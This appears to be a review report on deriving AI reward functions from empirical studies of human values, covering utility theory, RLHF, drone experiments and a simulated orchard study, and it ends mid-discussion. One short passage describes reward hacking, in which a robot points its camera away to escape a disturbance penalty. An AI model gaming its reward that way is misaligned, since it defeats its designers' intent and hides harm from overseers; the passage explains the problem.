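# Specifying AI reward functions from empirical studies of human values

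## Reward functions and the ethical content they lack

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions and learns to maximise the total of these numbers. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but outside games somebody has to write the rule. If the system's behaviour affects people or animals, this means assigning numbers to harms and wrongs such as an injury, a broken promise or an unfair share, and setting them in proportion to the system's other goals. Designers often have no principled basis for choosing these numbers.

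One proposal is to base reward functions on empirical research into what people value. Surveys, experiments, interviews, workshops and public deliberation produce evidence about human values, and proponents hope some of it can replace a designer's guess. To judge the proposal, we need to be clear about what a reward function is and which numbers it requires.

### Agents, rewards and utilities

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, whether a robot, a program or a person. The state describes those surroundings at one moment as a set of variables and their values. In each state the agent chooses from a set of actions, each of which leads, with some probability, to a new state. Most work assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, and a setting with this property is called a Markov decision process. A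 policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) sets out the framework in these terms, along with a reward function that takes the current state, the action and the resulting state and returns a number, which is negative when the designers mean a penalty. The agent searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

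The total usually gives less weight to later rewards. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of successive steps and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts for 8.1.

A utility function gives its numbers to outcomes, or to whole courses of events, and a higher number means a better one. Total discounted reward is a utility function of this kind. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write the utility of a course of events as

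u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is the first step, h is everything that follows, and an empty history has utility zero. Apply the formula to h, then to what remains of h, and with a constant discount factor the sum above comes back. Anyone who writes down a reward function and a discount factor has therefore ranked every possible course of events, including those that never crossed their mind.

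Someone's preferences must meet several conditions before a reward function can represent them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences over gambles fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Any two gambles must be comparable. Preferences must not be circular. Mixing the same third possibility into both gambles must not change the preference between them. And for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom for rewards that arrive step by step, which requires that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by that step's discount factor. The resulting reward function is unique except for its scale. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so a designer needs ratios, meaning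 how much of one bad thing is as bad as a given amount of another.

The reward hypothesis, which comes from Richard Sutton, is the claim that rewards can express any goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, quotes it as saying that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, and adds that its truth depends on what one means by goals and purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out a limitation that matters in ethics, which is that a reward function cannot encode goals that leave some things incomparable or incommensurable. For example, a single number cannot distinguish a person who cannot rank justice against mercy from one who finds them equally good.

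Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that an agent without a ranking may have no way to choose, and that societies do decide, when they have to, how much to spend on one person's health and another's schooling. He replies similarly to people who see ethics as a set of rules, arguing that a utility function can lower the score of each history according to the number and severity of the rules the agent breaks in it. Both replies have some force, but they show only that a machine needs numbers, not that people's values have matching magnitudes, and someone would still have to assign a severity to each rule.

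### Two routes across a farm

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a farm by two routes. Route A takes 3 minutes and disturbs a herd of cattle. Route B takes 6 minutes and disturbs nothing. The designers subtract 1 point per minute and c points per disturbance, and the trip is short enough to ignore discounting. Route A then scores −3 − c and route B scores −6, so the robot takes A when c is below 3 and B when c is above 3.

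A survey might find that people consider disturbing a herd of cattle worse than a one-minute delay. Even if that finding is sound, it shows only that c, the penalty for disturbing the herd measured in minutes of delay, is greater than 1. Going round the herd takes three extra minutes, so the robot drives through the cattle if c is 2 and goes round them if c is 4. Both settings agree with the survey. A larger sample or a near-unanimous result would not help designers choose between them, because the survey question was about a one-minute delay rather than a three-minute one.

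The designers could go back and ask whether c is more than three minutes, but the answer would only settle the choice for this farm on this day. If the cattle stand on route A only half the time, the expected score of A becomes −3 − c/2, and the threshold moves from 3 to 6. A robot that faces many detours and probabilities needs the value of c itself, which a ranking from bad to worse does not provide.

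### Five gaps

Knoks and Slavkovik describe a recent trend among researchers to treat moral good and evil as further goals for a user to specify, either in a separate reward function or as part of an overall one. They call this sensible but very general. The approach leaves out much ethical content, which this report groups into five gaps: coverage, meaning, weight, standing and justification. The literature divides these difficulties differently. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and sorted the problems under such headings as the expression of priorities, context, the aggregation of values, and stakeholders, the people whom a system's decisions affect or who have a recognised say in them.

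Coverage concerns which situations and features matter. Knoks and Slavkovik write that any workable account of a moral choice has to separate the relevant features from the rest. When someone decides whether to give money to Doctors Without Borders, for example, it matters that people are dying but not how tall the doctors are. A reward function gives no weight to a feature that has no term. The farm robot's reward function has a term for cattle but none for nesting birds, so the robot will drive over any number of nests to save a second. Designers also cannot list in advance every situation a system will meet, and the difficulty grows with the system's freedom to act.

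Developers must also decide what a value word requires in a particular setting, such as whether a cow counts as disturbed when it raises its head or only when it runs. McKinlay and colleagues observe that guidelines for AI too often state values in non-specific language, so developers have to interpret them for each system, and different interpretations may lead to inconsistent results. Two teams could both promise to respect animals and use the same c, yet build robots that behave quite differently because only one team's sensor triggers at a raised head.

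Weight, the missing c of the example, is how much one consideration counts against another. In a higher-stakes case from Hibbard, a robot police officer sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim and has to decide whether to shoot. Each of the two people may end up dead, wounded or not shot, which makes nine outcomes, and Hibbard gives each a value from 0 (both dead) to 1 (neither shot). He multiplies the values by assumed probabilities, adds them up, and gets 0.764 for shooting against 0.36 for holding fire, so the robot shoots. But his table counts harm to the victim four times as heavily as the same harm to the hitman. If the two count equally and the probabilities stay the same, shooting scores about 0.55 against 0.60 for holding fire, so the robot does not shoot. Hibbard fairly presents the table as only one way of assigning values, but the decision to shoot depends on those values.

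Programmers often settle such figures by trial and error, and designers still influence them when the public is consulted. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) sets out a reward for autonomous vehicles that adds a basic safety term to a term learned from human judgements, with default weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The designers therefore decide how much human preferences count. An optional term carries a penalty of −100 for deliberately using pedestrians as obstacles, which the designers made large enough that no achievable positive reward could outweigh it. Such a penalty suits an act that nobody should trade against anything, but it does not suit disturbing the cattle, since most people would presumably disturb a herd for a good enough reason.

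Standing covers whose judgements count and how to combine them. The farmer, the robot's owner and the customer waiting for the parcel will probably give different values for c, and the cattle cannot give one. Theorems in social choice theory, the study of how to merge individual judgements into a collective one, show that no rule for doing so meets every reasonable-looking requirement at once. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) concludes that social choice methods seem unable to settle the deeper questions of who has standing, what to measure and how to aggregate it. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites an argument by Seth Baum that choosing an aggregation rule is necessarily a moral choice by the system's designer. Taking a plain average is also such a choice, though the designer may not notice making it.

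A reward function based on measured attitudes needs a justification for binding a machine to those attitudes. Philosophers have long objected that facts about what people think cannot by themselves settle what is right. Knoks and Slavkovik make a more practical objection, that the standard approach lets people train an agent or comment on its behaviour without anyone asking whether the information they provide is suitable for the purpose. The form of a reward function is not ethically neutral either. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, an unfinished draft, Roff (2020) argues that an agent that maximises a reward signal reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the amount of pleasure it produces. Even if this comparison is only partly right, survey respondents who think some acts are simply forbidden may have their answers turned into quantities that a large enough benefit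 can outweigh.

Filling one gap does little to fill the others. A perfect measurement of c among delivery drivers would supply a weight, but no reason to ask drivers rather than other people.

### What the advocates propose

Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted the numbers to come from people but did not trust people to write their values down. He cited experiments in which researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces, asked which they preferred, and sometimes handed them the wrong one. Many of the men then explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Hibbard also expected statistical learning to work better than written rules for human values, as it had in machine translation, where learning from large samples of real language had produced better results than rules written by linguists.

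His design has two stages. The first program observes but cannot act. It builds a statistical model of the world and the people in it, partly from conversations that separate helper programs hold with one person each. The second program chooses actions by rating possible futures. It shows each future to the modelled people, who can look around in it and rate it between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the future's utility is the average of those ratings. The program uses modelled people because no living population could rate the huge number of futures it has to compare. In principle this deals with coverage. It also deals with weight, because a person who rates a whole future has already balanced everything in it.

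The scheme also depends on several other choices. The modelled people judge the future by their current values, because a program that used their later opinions could raise its score by altering the people. Parents or guardians answer for young children. The designers draw up the first list of people who count, and Hibbard suggests that those on the list could later decide by consensus whom to add. He concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding one person's number to another's, but defends the range from 0 to 1 as a counterpart of one person, one vote. He argues that the alternative to combining people's values is to use those of a single person, who would then be a dictator. He also considers John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off, and settles on a compromise in which the program passes each number through a curve before averaging, so that a gain for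 a dissatisfied person counts for more than the same gain for a contented one. The designer decides how much more it counts by choosing the curve.

Hibbard expects the average to filter out inconsistencies in individual answers. Averaging will filter out errors that differ from person to person, but if the way a future is presented biases everybody in the same direction, adding respondents won't remove that error. The scheme is also far from anything an engineer could build, and Hibbard says that nobody can compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe. The answers come from models of people, so their value depends on whether they match what the real people would say. Hibbard supports the assumption that they would match partly by analogy with long-married couples who can finish each other's sentences.

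Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that nobody planning to teach machines human values had given a satisfactory definition of them. The nearest formal notion, the utility function, treats a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and puts out a choice. Sotala thinks this leaves out too much. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also wish not to want it. In one psychological test, children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receive the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often keep pointing at the five even though they understand the rule. Inferring their preferences from this behaviour would lead to the wrong conclusion that they prefer fewer treats.

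A black box also gives no guidance in new situations. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above the land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes came, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. In Sotala's view, landowners lost little of substance, and the change made a new kind of travel possible. No one could have inferred that solution from a record of the old preference without the reasons behind it.

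Sotala therefore proposes to define human values as concepts that cover situations in which a person has previously found reward, and that carry a good or bad feeling which shifts with context. He bases this partly on animal studies, in which rats that normally dislike an intensely salty taste begin to want and like it when deprived of salt. The definition bears on coverage and meaning, since someone who knows what lies behind a value has a way to extend it to new cases. It also contains an ethical choice. The brain handles wanting and liking separately, and Sotala builds mainly on liking, on the intuition that the values that truly matter to us involve it. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Experiments can show that wanting and liking are separate, but they don't settle which one a machine should serve. In 2017 he urged more people with backgrounds in psychology or cognitive science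 to take up AI safety, and described defining human values as work for a full research programme.

Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, share the hope that psychology and neuroscience can help machines learn human values. A machine that starts with a good first guess about those values needs fewer examples to learn the rest, and may do less damage while learning. But large replication projects had by then found strikingly low success rates in several fields. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose identifying the "linchpin" findings about human values, on which whole bodies of work depend, and repeating those studies before anyone designs machines around them. Researchers would nominate candidates openly and debate them until they agreed. One suggested starting point is the results behind theories of emotion. Some scientists trace emotions to inherited programmes,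 while others hold that people largely construct them through social inference.

That dispute matters for the proposals because Sotala's definition rests on feeling, and Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, build on the view that the mind constructs emotions. They combine it with a psychological theory that people find an act more immoral the more clearly they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. If that is how people judge, a utility function that depends only on outcomes is too simple to model moral judgement. Such a function, U(s′), where s′ is the resulting state, gives the same value to scattering the herd by accident as to scattering it for fun, provided that the cattle end up in the same place. Aliman and Kester replace it with Uₓ(s, a, s′), the value that a particular perceiver x gives to the passage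 from state s to state s′ through action a. That value depends on the perceiver's bodily state, surroundings and past experience.

To collect such values, people would watch films of possible future events, or experience them in virtual reality, and rate them. Nobody could rate every event, so Aliman and Kester add an approximation. A society agrees on a list of measurable features that may matter, including emotional, cultural and legal ones. Each person picks features from the list, decides how value rises or falls with each, and gives them weights that add up to 1. The society's function is the sum of these personal functions. People can disagree about the weights as long as they agree on the list, on how to add up the functions, and on a test of whether the result does any good, such as satisfaction with the system over the years. Because moral judgements change, the society would repeat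 the exercise at intervals, like an election.

This is closer than Hibbard's scheme to a procedure that a real public could carry out, although Aliman and Kester had not tried it and left the first experiments to future work. The weights would need care, because giving 0.7 to animals and 0.3 to speed means nothing definite until somebody fixes how much disturbance and how much delay a full point represents. The method also requires agreement that people with different values may be unable to reach. Aliman and Kester allow representative experts to draw up the function on society's behalf, but someone would still have to choose those experts.

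### From answers to numbers

The evidence for any such scheme can come from stated choices, observed behaviour or deliberation. Researchers collect stated choices by giving people options in a survey or an experiment. To use behaviour, they watch what people do and infer the values that would explain it. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this inference by searching for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In deliberation, people hear reasons and one another's views before they give a judgement.

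None of these methods gives direct access to what people value. The reasons people give can be only loosely connected to their choices, as in the example of the men with the photographs, and the example of the children with the treats shows that behaviour can badly misrepresent what people want. Deliberation may produce more considered answers, but the participants have heard arguments that the wider public has not, and it is not obvious which group a machine should follow.

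Stated choices often take the form of pairwise comparisons, questions that ask a person to choose the better of two options. The Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into scores. It gives option i a score sᵢ and option j a score sⱼ, and sets the probability that a respondent chooses i over j at

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equal scores mean an even split. A gap of about 1.1 means three people in four choose the option with the higher score. To fit the model, a statistician finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

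In the farm example, this can give the missing value of c. Suppose researchers first ask about two harmless routes that differ by 2 minutes, and three in four respondents choose the shorter one. A gap of 1.1 then corresponds to 2 minutes. Next they ask about routes A and B, and three in four choose B, the longer route that spares the cattle. B must therefore be better than A by the equivalent of 2 minutes. Since B takes 3 minutes longer, disturbing the herd must be as bad as 5 extra minutes of travel, so c is 5.

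The answer depends on inferring how much better one option is from how many people prefer it, which is risky. Almost everybody prefers a clean cup to a slightly dirty one, so the model assigns them very different values, although the choice matters little. People may split 55 to 45 over two treatments for a dying patient, and the model then assigns the treatments nearly equal values. Converting everything into minutes avoids the crudest version of this mistake, but it still assumes that people answer as consistently about cows as about minutes. It also treats disagreement as random error around one shared value, when some people may simply care less about cows.

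Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea on a larger scale. People rate or compare samples of a system's behaviour. Engineers use these judgements to train a reward model, often with the Bradley–Terry formula, to predict how people would judge other behaviour. The reward model then supplies the reward during training, including for behaviour no person has seen. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) recommends exploring this approach for moral obligations, because a hand-written reward may not match the obligations as a human judge understands them. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that the moral behaviour of agents that learn this way does not carry over to new environments, and that these agents can offer no justification for a decision beyond having maximised the reward.

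Even if all five gaps in a reward function were filled, the trained system might not pursue what its designers meant. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without achieving the score's purpose. For example, if the farm robot detects disturbance through a camera, it can avoid the penalty by pointing the camera at the ground while it drives through the herd.

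## Drones: how large each reward and penalty should be

A drone that flies low over a game reserve frightens animals, so its designers have to decide how long a detour it should make to avoid them. The farm robot's designers lacked the same kind of number. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, compared two ways of finding such numbers for three simulated drones. One drone drops emergency aid on a disaster area, one crosses a game reserve, and one carries a defibrillator to a person in cardiac arrest. In one method a programmer set the rewards by hand, while in the other, which they call "modelled ethics", the rewards came from equations that specialists already use to predict disaster damage, animal populations and survival.

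Their approach partly competes with the proposal that machines should learn from people's answers. They argue that a machine should follow the models that guide specialists' decisions, not the intuitions of the people around it. They accept that moral principles come from people, and want the models to supply only the numbers that express those principles. If principles and numbers can be separated this cleanly, designers may need far less evidence about what people value.

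### Finding numbers by trial and error

A hand-set reward function is a list of cases with a constant for each, such as −10 for a collision and −50 for a collision that involves a child. The programmer has to think of every case and choose its constant. Rigley and colleagues cite a survey of self-driving research by Knox and colleagues (2023), in which the penalty for a collision ranged from −10 to −1,000. Only the ratios within one system matter, so this hundredfold difference doesn't prove that the programmers disagreed about collisions, though it isn't evidence of a shared standard either.

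In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design it. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to teach a simulated creature to feed itself. The creature lives on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

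Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed to describe the task, because in at least one grid layout the best policy under those rewards was not the best way to feed the agent. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Each number is a reasonable judgment of how good that condition is. But the agent maximizes its total reward by standing at the water and drinking indefinitely, which earns 0.3 on most steps and never feeds it. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, ranking conditions from worst to best, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

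Surveys of values could have the same problem. A respondent who rates a situation as mildly good is making the same kind of judgement as these experts, and a designer who copies the rating into a reward function may get an agent that lingers in mildly good situations.

Booth and colleagues also ran the task with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked them by how well the agent did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one (0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order). A penalty may therefore work because of some other setting of the program, so it shouldn't be treated as a measurement of how bad the penalised thing is.

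### Rewards from specialist models

Under modelled ethics, the drone earns 50 points for reaching its destination. On every other square of the map, it receives whatever the specialist model returns.

For the defibrillator, Rigley and colleagues took a formula from research on where to place public defibrillators. It gives the patient's chance of survival as

S(t) = 0.549 t^(−0.584)

where t is the time to the shock in minutes. For each square they set t to the flying time from there to the patient, plus one minute for packing, launching and setting up. The formula gives a survival chance of 0.549 at one minute, 0.366 at two and 0.143 at ten. To turn these into penalties, the program subtracts the best chance anywhere on the map. If that is 0.549, a square two minutes away costs 0.183 points and a square ten minutes away costs 0.406. The drone pays for each square it enters, so wandering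 costs more than flying straight.

The curve is steep at first and then nearly flat. Going from one minute to two lowers the patient's chance of survival by 18 percentage points, while going from nine to ten lowers it by less than one. By contrast, the *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness* states that every minute of delay reduces survival by 9%. A review, *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, reports that in Las Vegas casinos, 74% of patients survived to leave hospital if the first shock came within three minutes of a witnessed collapse, and 49% if it came later. The formula gives 29% at three minutes. These figures need not conflict, since people who collapse in front of witnesses in a casino may well have better chances than most, but a designer still has to decide whose survival the curve should describe.

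The reserve drone relies on the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of how predators and prey affect each other's numbers:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − axy

dy/dt = βxy − Dy

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate r until they approach K, the number the land can support, and a sets how fast predators kill them. The predators multiply as they feed, at a rate that depends on β, and die at rate D. For each square, the program compares the ecosystem as it would be without the drone with the ecosystem after the drone has scared some animals away, and the penalty is the size of the difference. Rigley and colleagues based the animals' reactions on published observations of how wild mammals responded to real drones.

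In the disaster case, three equations predict deaths, people affected and the cost of damage from an area's gross domestic product (GDP), size and population. Rigley and colleagues multiply the three predictions and treat the product as the area's need for aid. They subtract the highest product on the map from each square's product, so the neediest square scores zero and every other square scores below zero. Without that subtraction, the drone could have accumulated points by circling over a badly hit area, much as the creature did at the water.

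### Ninety runs

Rigley and colleagues built five maps for each of the three cases. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid with random starting points and destinations. They ran six reward functions on every map, for a total of 90 runs. One programmer had set five of the functions by hand, adjusting them from one attempt to the next, and the sixth was modelled.

The modelled reward did best in the game reserve. Its routes disturbed no wildlife on any of the five maps, while the hand-set rewards often sent the drone through the animals despite a penalty. This can happen when the penalty is too small relative to the reward for arriving. The first hand-set attempt took off 10 points for scaring wildlife, gave 100 for arriving, and had no penalty for ordinary steps. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Rigley and colleagues used, arriving on the eleventh step is worth 34.9 points and arriving on the fifteenth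 is worth 22.9. A four-step detour round a herd therefore loses 12 points, while flying through the herd loses at most 10. The programmer got the best results with a penalty of 50 and 10 points for arriving.

The disaster results were closer. Drones using the modelled reward relieved more total damage than the average for the five hand-set functions on four of the five maps, and more damage per square on three. On some maps the best hand-set function beat the modelled reward. In the defibrillator case, the modelled reward did better than the hand-set average but only equalled the best hand-set function, which took off one point for every square.

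Rigley and colleagues conclude that modelled ethics is more consistent than hand-set rewards and better on average. The consistency matters because the hand-set results varied considerably with the constants. The average is less useful, since a programmer who tries five reward functions will keep only the best one. Rigley and colleagues also acknowledge that one person wrote all the hand-set functions, so the runs cannot show how much programmers differ. In the defibrillator case, the hand-set agents learned with a discount factor of 0.6 and the modelled agent with 0.9. Tuning may have favoured those values, but Booth and colleagues' experiments make it hard to attribute the whole difference in results to the rewards.

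The scoring also favoured the models. Rigley and colleagues measured success by predicted damage in the disaster case and expected survival in the defibrillator case, and they built the modelled rewards from the same quantities. A hand-set function could do well only by agreeing with the model. This objection applies less to the reserve result, because one of its two measures was the change in animal numbers, which the hand-set functions also penalised. However, a small grid with a known effect for every square is far simpler than a real reserve.

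### Value choices inside the equations

Rigley and colleagues multiply deaths, people affected and costs because they assume the three are equally important. Doubling the cost of the damage therefore raises an area's score as much as doubling the number of deaths. Suppose 20 deaths are predicted in one area and 10 in another, with equal numbers of people affected, but the damage in the second area will cost three times as much. The second area gets the higher score. A rule that assigned a money value to each life and added the three figures could easily give the first area the higher score. The damage equations only predict the figures, so they can't be used to decide which rule is right.

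The product also favours richer areas, though this is hard to see from the formula. If two areas have GDPs of 100 and 200 in the units of the equations, and the terms for size and population are left out, the equations predict about 5% fewer deaths and 5% fewer people affected in the richer area, but 73% more damage in money. The richer area's score is therefore 56% higher, which gives the drone a stronger incentive to fly there. Relief workers would surely want to debate whether aid should go where the most property is at risk.

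Rigley and colleagues chose ecocentrism, the view that whole ecosystems matter morally, and their reserve penalty fits that view. It applies to any departure from the undisturbed ecosystem, so a rise in the number of prey can count as heavily as a fall. The equation measures numbers of animals and has no term for fear, so someone who cares about the suffering of individual animals would want a different one.

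Rigley and colleagues gave the drone 50 points for arriving in all three cases, although the models work on completely different scales. A survival chance lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty for a square in the defibrillator case never exceeds 0.55. If the drone arrives on the twelfth step instead of the eleventh, discounting alone takes 1.7 points off its final reward, so on a journey of that length the discount factor does more to hurry the drone than the survival curve does. In the disaster case, the constant terms of the three equations multiply to about 3.6 trillion, which makes the 50 points negligible unless somebody rescales the product.

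Rigley and colleagues say that their method requires careful choice of the model and of the reward for arriving. A person still sets the weights in both, so modelled ethics only changes where people make that choice.

### Thirteen engineers set the values

A year earlier, in *Hand-set reward function values*, the same group (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) had asked 13 computer scientists and engineers at PhD level to set values by hand. The researchers chose them because such people are more likely than philosophers to design autonomous systems. The participants got no training, because the researchers wanted their existing moral intuitions. They first said whether they cared about the environment for its own sake, only or mostly for what people gain from it, or not at all. Then they set rewards and penalties for two drones. One delivered life-saving medicine late, with delays in steps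 of 20 seconds and varying risks to the patient. The other scared away different shares of seven species, such as 65% of the elephants or 15% of the wildebeest.

The spread in the 13 respondents' answers would show how much a reward function depends on who writes it. The spreadsheet includes a standard deviation for each question, but the published description of the dataset gives only the method, not the figures.

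The answer scale has 11 points from −50 to +50, so the steps are 10 points wide if they are even. The mildest penalty is then −10 and the harshest −50, so a participant can rate one harm at most five times as bad as another, unless the lesser harm gets no penalty at all. Under the survival formula, 20 seconds of extra delay lowers a patient's chance of survival by about 3 percentage points if the shock would otherwise have come at two minutes, and by about 0.3 points if it would have come at ten. Even a participant who knew the medicine perfectly could not have recorded this roughly tenfold difference. The scale also gives no reason to think that −50 for a dying patient and −50 for a scattered herd mean the same amount of harm, and a drone that carries medicine across a reserve would need penalties that can be compared.

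The thirteen engineers are a small and unusual group. Rigley and colleagues did not present them as representative of the public, but they do represent the people who make these choices now.

### Calculating a weight

A designer who has already decided that an ethical objective must prevail can calculate how heavily to weight it. Rigley and colleagues mention a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for balancing an agent's own objective against an ethical one. It gives each policy two scores. The individual score measures how well the agent does its job. The ethical score loses a point whenever the agent breaks a norm and gains up to a point for a praiseworthy act. A program finds every policy that would be best under some positive weight on the ethical score. It then takes the two with the highest ethical scores and calculates the weight at which their combined scores are equal.

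In the example that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another walker, or carry it to a bin. Carrying it to the bin earns an individual score of 0.59 and an ethical score of 0.24. The next most ethical policy makes sure only that the rubbish hits nobody, and earns 1.43 and 0.12. With a weight of w on the ethical score, the two policies tie when

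0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w

which gives w = 7. With any weight above 7, the agent learns to use the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists in any finite setting where the agent can satisfy the ethical objective fully.

This replaces trial and error with a calculation, but the 7 does not measure how much civility matters. The weight would be higher if the bin were further away. On the farm, the method would set the penalty for disturbing cattle just above 3 minutes for a 3-minute detour and just above 60 minutes for an hour-long one. The robot would always go round, even when it had a good reason to disturb the herd. The method also needs the norms and the scores for praiseworthy acts to be supplied, assumes there are no real moral dilemmas, and handles one moral value at a time.

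When several values conflict, designers can rank them. In a design Knoks and Slavkovik describe, the agent first maximises the reward for the highest value, then the reward for the next, and so on, with its own task never at the top. This requires no weights, but someone still has to determine the order, and a strict order lets the slightest gain in a higher value justify any loss in a lower one. For example, if patients rank above wildlife, the medical drone may empty the reserve of animals to save one second.

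Researchers are still looking for ways to avoid hand-tuned penalties. Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* lists trial-and-error tuning among the faults of an earlier method for making agents obey norms, and describes a successor that treats each norm as a separate objective. *HAVA*, by Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), gives the agent a reputation between 0 and 1, which falls when it strays from written rules or from norms learned from human behaviour. The program multiplies any positive task reward by the reputation, so nobody has to set a penalty for each violation. But the user still chooses how quickly the agent recovers its reputation, which in effect sets how much a violation matters. In the paper's example, a shortcut across a lawn is worth about 86 points if the agent recovers its reputation in four steps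 and about 15 if it needs five.

### What is left to ask people

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes functions that measure how far an outcome serves each value from a function that represents how a particular person ranks outcomes when all the values are considered together. For a traveller who values efficiency, the measure might be the time a trip takes, counted as a negative amount. In the drone cases, the damage equations and the curve showing how fast survival falls after a cardiac arrest are measures of the first kind, for which a specialist model is usually better than a programmer's guess or a public vote.

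A survey could help determine how to weigh money against lives. Respondents would compare pairs of disaster areas with different predicted deaths and costs, and their choices could show how much damage they treat as equivalent to one death. They would be using the scientists' forecasts, and the scientists would no longer have to multiply three unlike quantities because they lack a better rule, though the gaps in standing and justification would remain.

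Even the measurement involves a choice that can't be settled with medical data, which is how to count survival with brain damage. The 2024 questionnaire asked engineers about delays that carried a high risk of brain damage, but the survival formula in the later experiments has no term for it. A patient who lives with severe injury therefore counts the same as one who recovers completely.

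## A simulated orchard: what respect means in practice

Cardiologists have a formula for how quickly the chance of survival falls after a cardiac arrest, but no specialist has one for respect, so a designer who wants a respectful robot has to find out what people think respect requires, and they may disagree. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a method in which a person explains a value to a program in conversation and the program turns the conversation into that person's own reward model. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is a shorter account of the same two studies.

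The first study used a simulated 6-by-6 grid divided into four 3-by-3 orchards, each belonging to one agent. Apples and rubbish were scattered around the grid. Participants judged the blue agent, which could enter any orchard and earned a reward for picking apples but nothing for collecting rubbish. Two of its neighbours never moved, and the third wandered.

### From comments to a reward

The person first names a value, such as respect. The program then picks a few varied runs of the game from a pool of more than 1,000 recordings. To do this, it turns each run into numbers that record where everything was at each step, groups similar runs, and takes the most typical run from each group. The person watches videos of these runs and explains in one to three sentences whether the agent behaved respectfully.

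A language model then receives the comments along with a text map of each run, in which letters stand for apples, rubbish and agents. It guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. In Blair and colleagues' example, the model guesses that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then suggests considering whether it helps to pick up rubbish and whether it steals apples. The person replies and, if they have changed their mind, can comment on the first runs again. The suggestions are meant to prompt reflection and to cover behaviour that matters to the person but may not have appeared in the few runs they watched.

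Next, the program looks for the run it finds hardest to judge. For each run in a second pool, the model gives a probability p₁ to the word "respectful" and p₀ to "disrespectful". The uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9. The person comments on the most uncertain run, and the program adds the comment to the conversation. In principle this repeats until every run's uncertainty is below a set limit, but in the studies each person did it only once, to save time.

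The finished reward model is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. Given a new run, it returns 1 if it predicts that this person would call the run respectful, and 0 if not. This addresses what the person means by respect, but not how much weight respect should get. Taking one apple from a neighbour and stripping the whole orchard may both score 0, and a designer who has to balance respect against the harvest still doesn't know how many extra apples would offset a disrespectful act.

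### Twelve features of respect

The 21 participants came from the University of Waterloo in Canada and were aged 18 to 39. They spent an average of 16 minutes in the dialogue, then all labelled the same 50 further runs as respectful or not.

In the conversations, Blair and colleagues found 12 features that people used to decide. The most common was whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. Others included taking a neighbour's apples, blocking or following another agent, and entering an orchard while its owner was away. Some participants thought it acceptable to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done the same first. One participant used a single feature and three used seven. Only one pair of participants used the same set. People combined features differently too, for example by ranking them or applying one only under certain conditions.

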